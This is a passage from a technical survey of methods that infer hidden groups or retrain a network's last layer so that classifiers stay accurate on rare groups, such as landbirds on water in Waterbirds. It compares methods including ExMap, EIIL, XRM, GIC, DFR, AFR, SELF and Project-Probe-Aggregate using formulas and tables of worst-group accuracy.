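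ExMap assumes that when a classifier relies on the spurious feature, its heatmaps show a recognisable pattern, such as relevance in the background instead of on the bird. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining with ExMap's pseudo-groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than the same retraining with true validation groups. On four other image datasets, it came within 2 to 8 points of the accuracy with true groups.

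ExMap also outperformed GEORGE, but the original GEORGE runs Group DRO on the training set, so the two methods differ in more than what they cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues addressed this by combining GEORGE's clusters with last-layer retraining. This version came much closer to ExMap's score than the other methods without group labels did, but it still scored lower.

### Splitting each class by distance

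*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) splits each class with a simpler rule that needs no clustering algorithm. An example goes into the presumed minority if its features are closer to another class's mean than to its own class's mean. For example, if most circles in a dataset are red and most stars are purple, the average circle is reddish, and a purple circle may be closer to the average star than to the average circle.

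They prove that the rule works in a simple model if the spurious feature is strong enough. The class *y* and the attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability ρ. The features are *Ba*, *y* and some noise, so *B* is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. Subtracting an example's squared distance to the other class's mean from its squared distance to its own gives

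$$d(x)=-4\left[\,1+(2\rho-1)B^2\,a\,y\,\right]$$

For majority examples *ay* = 1, so *d* is always negative. For minority examples *ay* = −1, and *d* is positive only if (2ρ − 1)*B*² exceeds 1. This requires *B* to be above about 1.05 when the correlation is 95%, and above about 1.41 when it is 75%.

The method then corrects the features. It averages the means of a class's two parts with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centred if class and attribute were unrelated. It learns to rescale each feature so that all examples of the class move towards this centre, then refits the classifier on equal numbers of majority and minority examples. The correction takes seconds because the network stays fixed.

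The split carries information about the groups. When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts with random samples on Waterbirds, WGA fell from 91.1% to 74.0%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, their method reached 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for JTT and 74.5% for Group DRO. The method uses no group labels, but it learns the feature correction from validation data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work when the spurious correlation is weaker.

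### EIIL: searching for the worst partition

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, which treats the partition itself as something to optimise. Its parts are called environments, meaning subsets of the data in which the spurious correlation may differ. A model satisfies the invariance principle if the same classifier is the best one in every environment. EIIL takes a fixed reference model, such as one trained by ERM, and looks for the environments in which that model violates the principle most:

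$$\max_q\;\sum_e\left(\left.\frac{\partial R_e(w,q)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\qquad\text{with}\quad R_e(w,q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)}{\sum_i q_i(e)}$$

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the reference model's score for example *i*, ℓ is the loss, and *q<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the example belongs to environment *e*. The number *w* multiplies all the scores. If a slightly larger or smaller *w* would reduce the loss in an environment, the derivative is not zero and the model is not optimal there.

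A small example shows which partition this favours. The data contain 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, with 45 of each on their usual background and 5 on the other. The reference model uses only the background and gives a probability of 90% to the bird usually found on it, so its scores are ±log 9 ≈ ±2.2. With the usual two-class loss, the derivative is −2.2 × 0.1 = −0.22 for each image of a bird on its usual background and 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98 for each image of a bird on the other.

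| Partition | First environment | Second environment | Derivatives | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bird | 45 usual, 5 unusual | 45 usual, 5 unusual | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| By background | 45 usual, 5 unusual | 45 usual, 5 unusual | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| By whether bird and background match | 90 usual | 10 unusual | −0.22 and 1.98 | 3.96 |

No partition can score higher than the last one, because −0.22 and 1.98 are the lowest and highest averages an environment can have. Combining this partition with the bird labels recovers all four groups exactly. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) gives the same rule in general form, putting examples whose label and spurious feature agree in one environment and the rest in another.

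The recovery is exact only because the reference model ignores the bird. With two classes, an example's derivative is positive exactly when the reference model misclassifies it, so the search tends to separate mistakes from correct predictions. EIIL therefore depends on a suitably biased first model, much as JTT does. *ZIN* (2022) similarly criticizes the partition for depending on the given model and having no theoretical guarantee. It also proves that groups cannot always be inferred without further information.

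### XRM: twin networks

XRM avoids the problem of memorisation by training two networks, each on a different half of the data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes how XRM infers environments from each network's confident mistakes on the half it did not train on, and so cannot have memorised.

XRM also makes the twins more biased as they train. If one network confidently predicts a different class for an example in the other half, XRM changes the example's label to that prediction. A landbird on water may be relabeled "waterbird", which removes a counterexample to the rule that water means waterbird from the other twin's training data. Finally, XRM splits the examples into two groups by whether their original labels match the held-out predictions.

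XRM works if confident mistakes on held-out data come mainly from the spurious feature. It needs no group labels, even for validation, because it infers environments for the validation set too.

### GIC: comparing two datasets

A single dataset may not reveal which of two predictive features is spurious, but a second one with a different correlation can. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to predict the unknown attribute from a network's features. Its prediction *â* should correlate strongly with the class in the training data, but the relationship should change in a comparison dataset. Their method, GIC, minimises

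$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\Big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\Big)$$

The cross-entropy *H* is small when *â* predicts the class well. The KL divergence measures how much the relationship between *â* and the class differs between the datasets, and γ is the weight on this divergence.

In Han and Zou's version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label for 80% of the training images but only 50% of the comparison images. Shape matches the label for about 75% of the images in both sets. The KL divergence would be about 0.19 for an attribute classifier that used colour and zero for one that used shape, so the second term favours colour.

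The comparison data can be the validation set or unlabelled images from elsewhere. If it has no class labels, GIC compares the distribution of features instead. Han and Zou also built comparison data by resampling their data according to a first model's mistakes.

GIC found more than 60% of the minority examples on each of the four datasets tested, and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and Colored MNIST. Its errors were related to appearance. On CelebA, 91.7% of the errors were women whom it classified as men, typically those with short hair.

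Han and Zou also tested how much a better partition helps. They inferred groups with an ordinary ERM model, with EIIL's search and with GIC, then used each partition in several training methods, including Mixup, which trains on blends of images that share either a class or an attribute, but not both. The table gives WGA on CelebA.

| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Downsampling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
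| ERM | 77.2% | 78.5% | 80.6% |
| EIIL's search | 81.7% | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| GIC | 82.1% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

The training method matters about as much as the choice of groups. With GIC's groups, switching from Group DRO to Mixup gains 7.3 points, and with Mixup, switching from ERM's groups to GIC's gains 8.8 points. On Waterbirds, GIC with Mixup reached 86.3%, only 0.6 points more than EIIL's search with Mixup.

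It is surprising that GIC works on CelebA, because the training and validation sets have almost the same group proportions, which leaves little difference for the KL term to detect. Han and Zou suggest that the attribute classifier, like an ERM model, learns gender in this case mainly because gender is easy to learn. In a test with almost identical proportions, the results varied more between runs. When they enlarged the two smallest inferred groups in the comparison data and ran GIC again, worst-group accuracy with downsampling rose from 86.1% to 89.1%.

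### Correct-n-Contrast: using groups to shape the features

Correct-n-Contrast uses a simple partition but a different kind of second model. It uses the predictions of a first ERM model to estimate the spurious attribute, so an image the model classifies as a waterbird probably has a water background. For each image, it then selects images of the same class with a different prediction and images of a different class with the same prediction.

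The second model learns to give the same-class images similar features and the different-class images dissimilar ones. Landbirds on land and landbirds on water therefore get similar features, which depend less on the background. The method assumes that the first model's predictions follow the spurious attribute.

On a Colored MNIST variant with five classes and a 99.5% correlation, Correct-n-Contrast reached 77.4% worst-group accuracy in results collected by Garg and colleagues, slightly below Group DRO's 78.5%. It can lower average accuracy, though. On CivilComments, Han and Zou list its average as 81.7%, compared with 92.1% for ERM.

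### A tree of easy and hard examples

Most of these methods discard the partition after training, but the one Garg and colleagues published in June 2026 builds it into the model. The first round trains one output per class for only one to three epochs. Each class is then split into an easy branch for the examples the model classified correctly and a hard branch for the others. The next round trains a separate output for every branch, and the process can repeat. A new image is assigned the class of the branch with the highest score.

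Like JTT, the tree needs the network to learn the spurious feature first. Suppose that the first round's predictions follow the attribute except in a fraction ε of cases, and that class and attribute agree with probability ρ. The share of minority examples among the mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is about 72%. It is sensitive to small error rates in the majority, and would fall to 50% if ε were 0.05.

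On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, while the easy branches kept about 90% of the two majority groups. On CelebA, the hard blond branch received 73.3% of the blond men, but the easy one kept only 74.2% of the blond women. The training set has 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so if just under 5% of the women went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there. Garg and colleagues warn of this risk when groups differ greatly in size.

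They chose all settings without group labels, using the lowest accuracy among the inferred branches as a substitute for WGA. During training, this substitute and true WGA ranked models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA.

The correlation was only 0.43 on a version of MNIST that separates digits 0–4 from 5–9 and has very few eights. ERM's worst-group accuracy was already 93.9%, and the tree's was 93.7%. The eights are rare but not especially hard to learn, so the model's early mistakes are a less reliable way to identify them.

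### ProME: splitting at the median

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, published in August 2026, measure how clearly an example's features support its class label. After a few epochs of ERM, ProME averages the features of each class into a prototype, μ. Each example then gets a margin

$$s(x,y)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_y\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_{y'}\big)$$

where φ(*x*) is its feature vector, *y* its class and *y′* the other class. If the network has learned the spurious feature first, minority examples should have low margins. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with a penalty on differences between the halves.

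A median split needs no estimate of the minority's size, but it can't produce a pure minority group when the minority is small. In a plot of Waterbirds test images, 68% of the low-margin half had a mismatched bird and background, compared with 1% of the high-margin half. But only 240 of the 4,795 training images are mismatched, so even with a perfect ranking, only about 10% of the low-margin half would be mismatched.

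ProME uses group labels after this stage. It saves several versions of the network, fits a new final layer for each on validation data, weighting all groups equally, and keeps the version with the best validation WGA. Wang and colleagues varied the first stage on Waterbirds to see how much it contributes.

| First stage | WGA before refitting | WGA after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
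| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by the margins of a separate, fixed model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No penalty, so the split has almost no effect | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The split makes a clear difference before refitting but almost none afterwards, when the four results are within 1.3 points of each other. ProME's full version reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network with the same group labels gives 92.9% and 88.3%. ProME's lead is much larger on CivilComments, at 78.7% against 70.1%. The split is unlikely to explain this lead either, because variants of the first stage differed by only 0.34 points after refitting in a shorter test.

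### Comparing the scores

The next table sorts the methods by their use of group labels. The figures for XRM and Correct-n-Contrast come from Wang and colleagues, and the figure for ExMap comes from Garg and colleagues. Both report figures for EIIL that differ from Han and Zou's, so the table gives the range.

| Method | Use of group labels | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
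| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| ExMap with last-layer retraining | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Cluster-based correction (Li and colleagues) | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Tree (Garg and colleagues) | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| EIIL | Model selection | 77.2–87.3% | 81.3–83.3% |
| GIC with Mixup | Early stopping | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Model selection | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer and model selection | 93.1% | 89.3% |

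Papers don't always agree on whether a method uses group labels. Han and Zou place GIC among the methods that need none, although they use validation group labels to decide when to stop training. Without those labels, GIC's worst-group accuracy falls from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds and from 89.4% to 86.9% on CelebA. Li and colleagues list JTT and Correct-n-Contrast as using no validation group labels, while Wang and colleagues list both as using them for model selection.

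Access to the validation images can matter even without their group labels. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land. The validation set has more, and ExMap and the cluster-based correction both learn from it. When Wang and colleagues refit the last layer of the same ProME networks on group-balanced data, WGA on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images.

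On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was only 1.8 points. CelebA is therefore a better test of whether a method has found the groups. XRM reaches 89.1% on it, about the same as Group DRO with true labels (88.9%). Of the other methods in the table that use no group labels, the tree comes closest at 86.1%, although GEORGE reaches 87.3% with BiT's features.

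## Is retraining the last layer enough when groups are unknown?

On Waterbirds, most of ProME's gain came from refitting the final layer, and its inferred groups made almost no difference after that. If this holds more widely, most of the network can keep its ERM weights.

A classification network has a feature extractor, which turns an input *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), and a last layer, which computes the class scores *W*φ(*x*) + *b*. Refitting *W* and *b* is enough if the features of a Waterbirds image describe both the bird and the background, but *W* gives the background more weight. If the features described only the background, no last layer could recognise the bird.

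### What ERM features contain

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

| Training images | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
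| Background matches the bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the unusual background, and it did badly on such images. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds.

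These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on Dominoes. Each Dominoes image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, which determines the class, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the class in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their features could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less accurate on photographs of cars and trucks, unless at least 1% of the training images broke the correlation.

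### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this test into a training method:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set.
2. Downsample the validation examples so that all groups are the same size.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the features of these examples, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

The third step is a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights:

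$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(W\phi(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\,\|W\|_1$$

where *m* is the number of balanced examples and ‖*W*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This L1 penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. On CelebA, each subset has only 728 images, because the validation set contains 182 blond men.

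DFR needs no group labels for training images, but it uses validation group labels both to fit the last layer and to choose λ. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR closes about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on MultiNLI, and on the other datasets it closes nearly all of the gap or surpasses Group DRO.

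But a new last layer can only use information that the features already contain. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. When the two conflicted, the original network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

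### How much does class balance contribute?

The simplest way to run DFR without group labels is to balance the classes instead of the groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compared the two approaches in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, using half of each validation set. They scored CivilComments on the four coarser groups, so their figures for that dataset are higher than those in the previous table.

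| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Class balancing helps partly because it changes the balance of groups. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so giving blond people half the total weight raises blond men's share of that total from 0.9% to about 3%. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so class balancing changes almost nothing. The Waterbirds score is high without any balancing because the validation set has an even split of backgrounds.

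A modest number of minority examples can provide most of the benefit of group-balanced data. LaBonte and colleagues started from such data and replaced part of the worst group with other examples from the same class. Averaged over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the original worst-group examples gave 67% of the gain over ERM. On CelebA, that meant 23 blond men among 368 images.

They also reported a "free lunch" from training a network on 95% of the data and refitting its last layer on the other 5%, with the classes balanced both times. On three of the datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data, with no group labels even for tuning. On MultiNLI it lowered accuracy, perhaps because the network needed the held-out 5%. The gains were puzzling because both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

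In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method works and ruled out their first hypothesis, neural collapse, because the networks did not collapse within the usual training time. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples don't collapse in this way, so they might have given the new last layer more useful information about the minority.

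Group balance explained the results better. Last-layer retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly.

*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by a co-author of the "free lunch" study, offers a possible explanation for why class-balanced ERM did so much worse in that experiment. Zhang finds that showing the rare class more often, or giving it more weight, frequently makes worst-group accuracy collapse on imbalanced data. Discarding examples of the common class avoids this but can remove valuable minority examples, so Zhang combines partial discarding with resampling.

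The "free lunch" baseline drew each class equally often, a balancing method prone to collapse, so its low score may reflect poor class balancing over a long training run. Consistent with this, Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining can match the best class-balanced network even when the first stage was badly balanced.

### AFR: weighting by the first model's confidence

Class balancing can't distinguish blond men from blond women. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also uses the first model's predictions. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Like XRM, AFR relies on the network's mistakes on unseen examples, so unlike JTT it doesn't need to stop the first stage early.

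Example *i* in the held-out part gets the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class, and β<sub>y</sub> is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class *y*. The setting γ controls how strongly AFR favours examples that the model gets wrong. With γ = 0, only class balancing remains. With γ = 4, an example with a probability of 0.05 has about 37 times the weight of an example from the same class with a probability of 0.95. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

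On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an even split. AFR reached a WGA of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, higher than JTT on all but CivilComments. On chest X-rays from two sources, where the source correlates with pneumonia, AFR raised WGA from 4.4% to 56.0%, compared with 59.8% for DFR.

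No value of γ balanced the groups in CelebA, because blond women receive most of the extra weight, much as they make up most of JTT's error set. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose the weights from only the class labels and the first model's predictions. It couldn't balance the groups either, so a better formula using the same two signals probably wouldn't help much. WGA reached 86% with weights based on the true groups.

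AFR uses validation group labels to choose γ and the strength of the penalty, and to decide when to stop refitting. Without any such tuning, after a fixed 100 steps, the best γ depended on the dataset:

| γ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

All but one of these results exceed the ERM baselines of 72.6% and 47.2%. But a γ of 8, which is nearly the best on Waterbirds, is 20 points worse on CelebA than a γ of 2.

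### SELF: selecting mistakes or disagreements

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also by LaBonte and colleagues, picks a small set of held-out examples instead of weighting them all. It compares two outputs for each example and keeps the *n* examples with the largest difference:

$$D=\arg\max_{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}\;\sum_{x\in S} c\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

Here *X* is the held-out data, *f* is a trained model, *g* is what SELF compares it with, and *c* measures the difference between them. In the misclassification variants, *g* is the correct class and *f* is either the final ERM model or a version saved early in training. In the disagreement variants, *f* is the final model and *g* is either the early version or the final model with some neurons in its last layer randomly switched off (dropout).

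SELF then balances the classes in *D* and continues training the existing last layer, because a new layer would easily overfit so few examples. The disagreement variants need class labels only for the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20. All variants use validation group labels for tuning. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of WGA over three runs.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
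|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1 ± 1.9% | 80.2 ± 6.4% | 65.0 ± 4.0% | 80.5 ± 1.6% |
| Misclassified by final model | 92.6 ± 0.8% | 83.0 ± 6.1% | 72.2 ± 2.2% | 62.7 ± 4.6% |
| Misclassified by early model | 92.2 ± 0.7% | 80.4 ± 3.9% | 73.3 ± 1.2% | 65.8 ± 7.6% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5% | 85.7 ± 1.6% | 68.7 ± 3.4% | 69.9 ± 5.2% |
| Disagreement with early model | 93.0 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 0.9% | 70.7 ± 2.5% | 79.1 ± 2.1% |

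On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as the network trained, so the early model was less biased than the later one. Disagreement between the two models can reveal minority examples whichever model is more biased, which may be why selecting examples by disagreement worked better on this dataset than selecting them by misclassification.

The random baseline makes these gains less impressive. On CelebA, random selection scored 6.5 points higher than retraining on all the class-balanced data, although its results varied widely. On CivilComments, it was the best of the five. Careful selection has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, so some of SELF's improvement elsewhere probably comes from the gentler fine-tuning or from choosing its settings with group labels.

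### RAD-UW: exposing the spurious feature with sparsity

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAD-UW, a method for data whose attribute labels are unreliable. RAD-UW keeps the network fixed and fits two linear classifiers to its features, one after the other. The first has a very strong L1 penalty, and RAD-UW flags every example it gets wrong. The second has its own L1 penalty, and its training multiplies the loss of each flagged example by a factor *c*. The first stage resembles JTT's identification model but uses the L1 penalty instead of early stopping.

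The L1 penalty matters because of how it treats small weights. If *R* is the average loss without the penalty, the weight *w<sub>j</sub>* of feature *j* stays at exactly zero whenever

$$\left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_j}\right|<\lambda$$

Under an L1 penalty, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if moving that weight away from zero reduces the loss faster than it increases the penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds λ*w<sub>j</sub>*², which is almost zero for a tiny weight, so many weak features can keep some influence.

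Stromberg and colleagues argue that a strong L1 penalty on imbalanced data leaves mainly the spurious features. A classifier that uses only these features misclassifies minority examples, so its errors can be used to find them. Under an L2 penalty, many small contributions from core features could correct some of these errors and hide the minority examples. DFR uses the L1 penalty for the opposite purpose. Its data are balanced, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the class and the penalty tends to remove it.

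They tested each combination of penalties, with these worst-group accuracies:

| First stage | Second stage | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L1 | 94.1% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 81.6% |
| L1 | L2 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| L2 | L1 | 94.0% | 92.2% | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| L2 | L2 | 93.9% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% |

On CelebA, switching the first stage from an L1 to an L2 penalty lowers accuracy by 15 to 18 points, while switching the second stage lowers it by only 1 to 4. The L1 penalty clearly helps identify useful examples on CelebA and CivilComments, but hardly matters on the two artificial datasets. The test supports the explanation only indirectly, because it measures accuracy, not which features the first classifier keeps.

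The benefit of using the flagged examples instead of only balancing classes also varies widely by dataset. RAD-UW beat upweighting the rarer class by 9.6 points on CelebA, 3.5 on MultiNLI, 1.1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CivilComments. Upweighting with correct group labels still did better than RAD-UW on CelebA, at 86.1%, and on MultiNLI, at 74.3% compared with RAD-UW's 68.5%. RAD-UW also needs a validation set with correct group labels to choose both penalties and the factor *c*.

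### Project-Probe-Aggregate: using class names

Models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and captions, offer another way to isolate the spurious feature. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" corresponds to a direction in that space. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses these directions in three steps.

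The first step, projection, removes the class names from the image features. If the rows of *Z* are the text features of the class names, the matrix

$$\Pi=I-Z^\top\left(ZZ^\top\right)^{-1}Z$$

removes everything that lies along them. A linear classifier trained on Π*x*, where *x* now stands for the features of an image, must rely more on whatever else predicts the class, such as the background.

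The second step, probing, combines the class label with whether this biased classifier was right or wrong. With two classes, this gives four pseudo-groups. A new linear classifier learns to predict the pseudo-group *g* from the full features, with the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\left(h_g+\tau\log\pi_g\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(h_k+\tau\log\pi_k\right)}$$

where *h<sub>g</sub>* is the score for pseudo-group *g*, π<sub>g</sub> is its share of the training data, and τ is a setting near 1. A group with a 1% share starts with a handicap of about 4.6, so the classifier must learn a higher score for it. At test time the handicap disappears. The third step, aggregation, adds the weights of the pseudo-groups in each class to give one score per class.

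Zhu and colleagues present the result of aggregation as the classifier with the lowest possible average error across groups, but their argument has a gap because the optimal classifier would add the ratios P(*g* | *x*)/P(*g*) for the groups in each class, whereas aggregation adds their logarithms. If the first class has ratios of 8 and 1/8 and the second has 2 and 2, adding the ratios picks the first class (8.1 against 4), while adding their logarithms picks the second (0 against 1.4).

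The method works well in practice despite this. The table shows worst-group accuracy (WGA) with a small CLIP model. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained by ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Without the correction for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
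| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| With true groups in place of pseudo-groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

On CelebA, projection adds 21 points and brings the method within half a point of its result with true groups. With the same CLIP model, DFR reached only 80.0% and AFR only 53.4%, so scores from conventional networks don't carry over to CLIP. The method trains 4,096 parameters but uses validation group labels to select the final model.

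The pseudo-groups are still far from exact. On Waterbirds, the flagged images included 80.4% of the worst group, but only 44.3% of the flagged images belonged to that group. For JTT, the figures were 78.6% and 24.1%. To test how much errors matter, Zhu and colleagues picked a share of the training images at random and gave each one a random pseudo-group from its own class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high when this share was below 10%.

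This is a mild test, because with two pseudo-groups per class, about half of the random replacements would leave the label unchanged. The method's real errors are also unlikely to be random. The method also depends on CLIP encoding the meaning of the class names, which it may not do well for specialised tasks such as diagnosing disease from X-rays.

### HSFM: editing the features

A more recent method, *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, March 2026), changes the examples used to fit the last layer. It starts with the features of a small class-balanced set of training images and adjusts them so that a last layer trained on them has a low loss on the hardest validation images in each class. This can make majority examples more like the missing minority ones. When the researchers turned the edited features back into pictures, landbirds originally shown on land appeared on water.

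HSFM uses validation group labels only for model selection. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, about the same as DFR. The CelebA figure is not directly comparable, since Yazdan Parast and colleagues removed most of the non-blond training images to balance the classes. On a version of MetaShift with only 81 validation images, HSFM scored 77.2% and DFR 72.8%. DFR has to fit its last layer to those few images, while HSFM uses them only to guide its changes to the training features.

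### Cost and variance

Last-layer methods add little training time because they can compute each image's features once and store them. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR added an average of 6% to ERM's training time, while JTT added 205% and Correct-n-Contrast 550%. (The last figure uses times from the original Correct-n-Contrast paper, so the hardware may differ.) The advantage grows with tuning. Qiu and colleagues searched 165 combinations of γ and penalty strength on Waterbirds with a single trained network, whereas JTT has to train its final network again for every new combination of settings.

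Variance depends more on how a method selects its data than on how many layers it trains. With true group labels on CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues got 84.1 ± 3.3% when they downsampled the groups once and refitted the last layer. Averaging ten such fits, as DFR does, gave 87.3 ± 0.5%. Upweighting gave 86.1% with no variation, because it uses every example instead of a random subset.

Stromberg and colleagues also describe RAD-UW as much more stable than SELF, comparing RAD-UW's standard deviation of 0.02 points on CelebA with SELF's published 6.1. But when they ran SELF's misclassification variant on their own stored features, its standard deviation was also 0.02, and the two methods' accuracies were almost identical. The published figure probably includes differences between separately trained networks, which don't appear when every run starts from the same features.

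## How many group labels are still needed, and what do they buy?

Just Train Twice (JTT), AFR and many of the other methods described so far train without group labels but use them to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning three methods in two ways. They first chose the settings with the highest average validation accuracy, which requires only class labels. They then chose the settings with the highest validation worst-group accuracy (WGA), which requires a group label on every validation example. The table shows the resulting test WGA.

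| Method | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by WGA | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 36.1% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 75.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 24.4% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| JTT | 40.6% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 86.7% |

JTT loses half its WGA on CelebA when it is tuned without group labels. All three methods then fall below the 47.2% WGA of standard training (ERM), but this comparison favours ERM because Liu and colleagues tuned it by WGA.

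Tuning for average accuracy favours the wrong settings. JTT with an upweighting factor of 1 is ERM, and JTT's usual settings lower average accuracy, so tuning by the average moves it closer to ERM. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning also tends to select weaker penalties on large parameters and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise minority examples.

A method called annotation-free can still use group labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, refit the last layer on equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images. They need no group labels for the refitting, but they do need them to choose the number of images, which they base on worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

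### How small can the validation set be?

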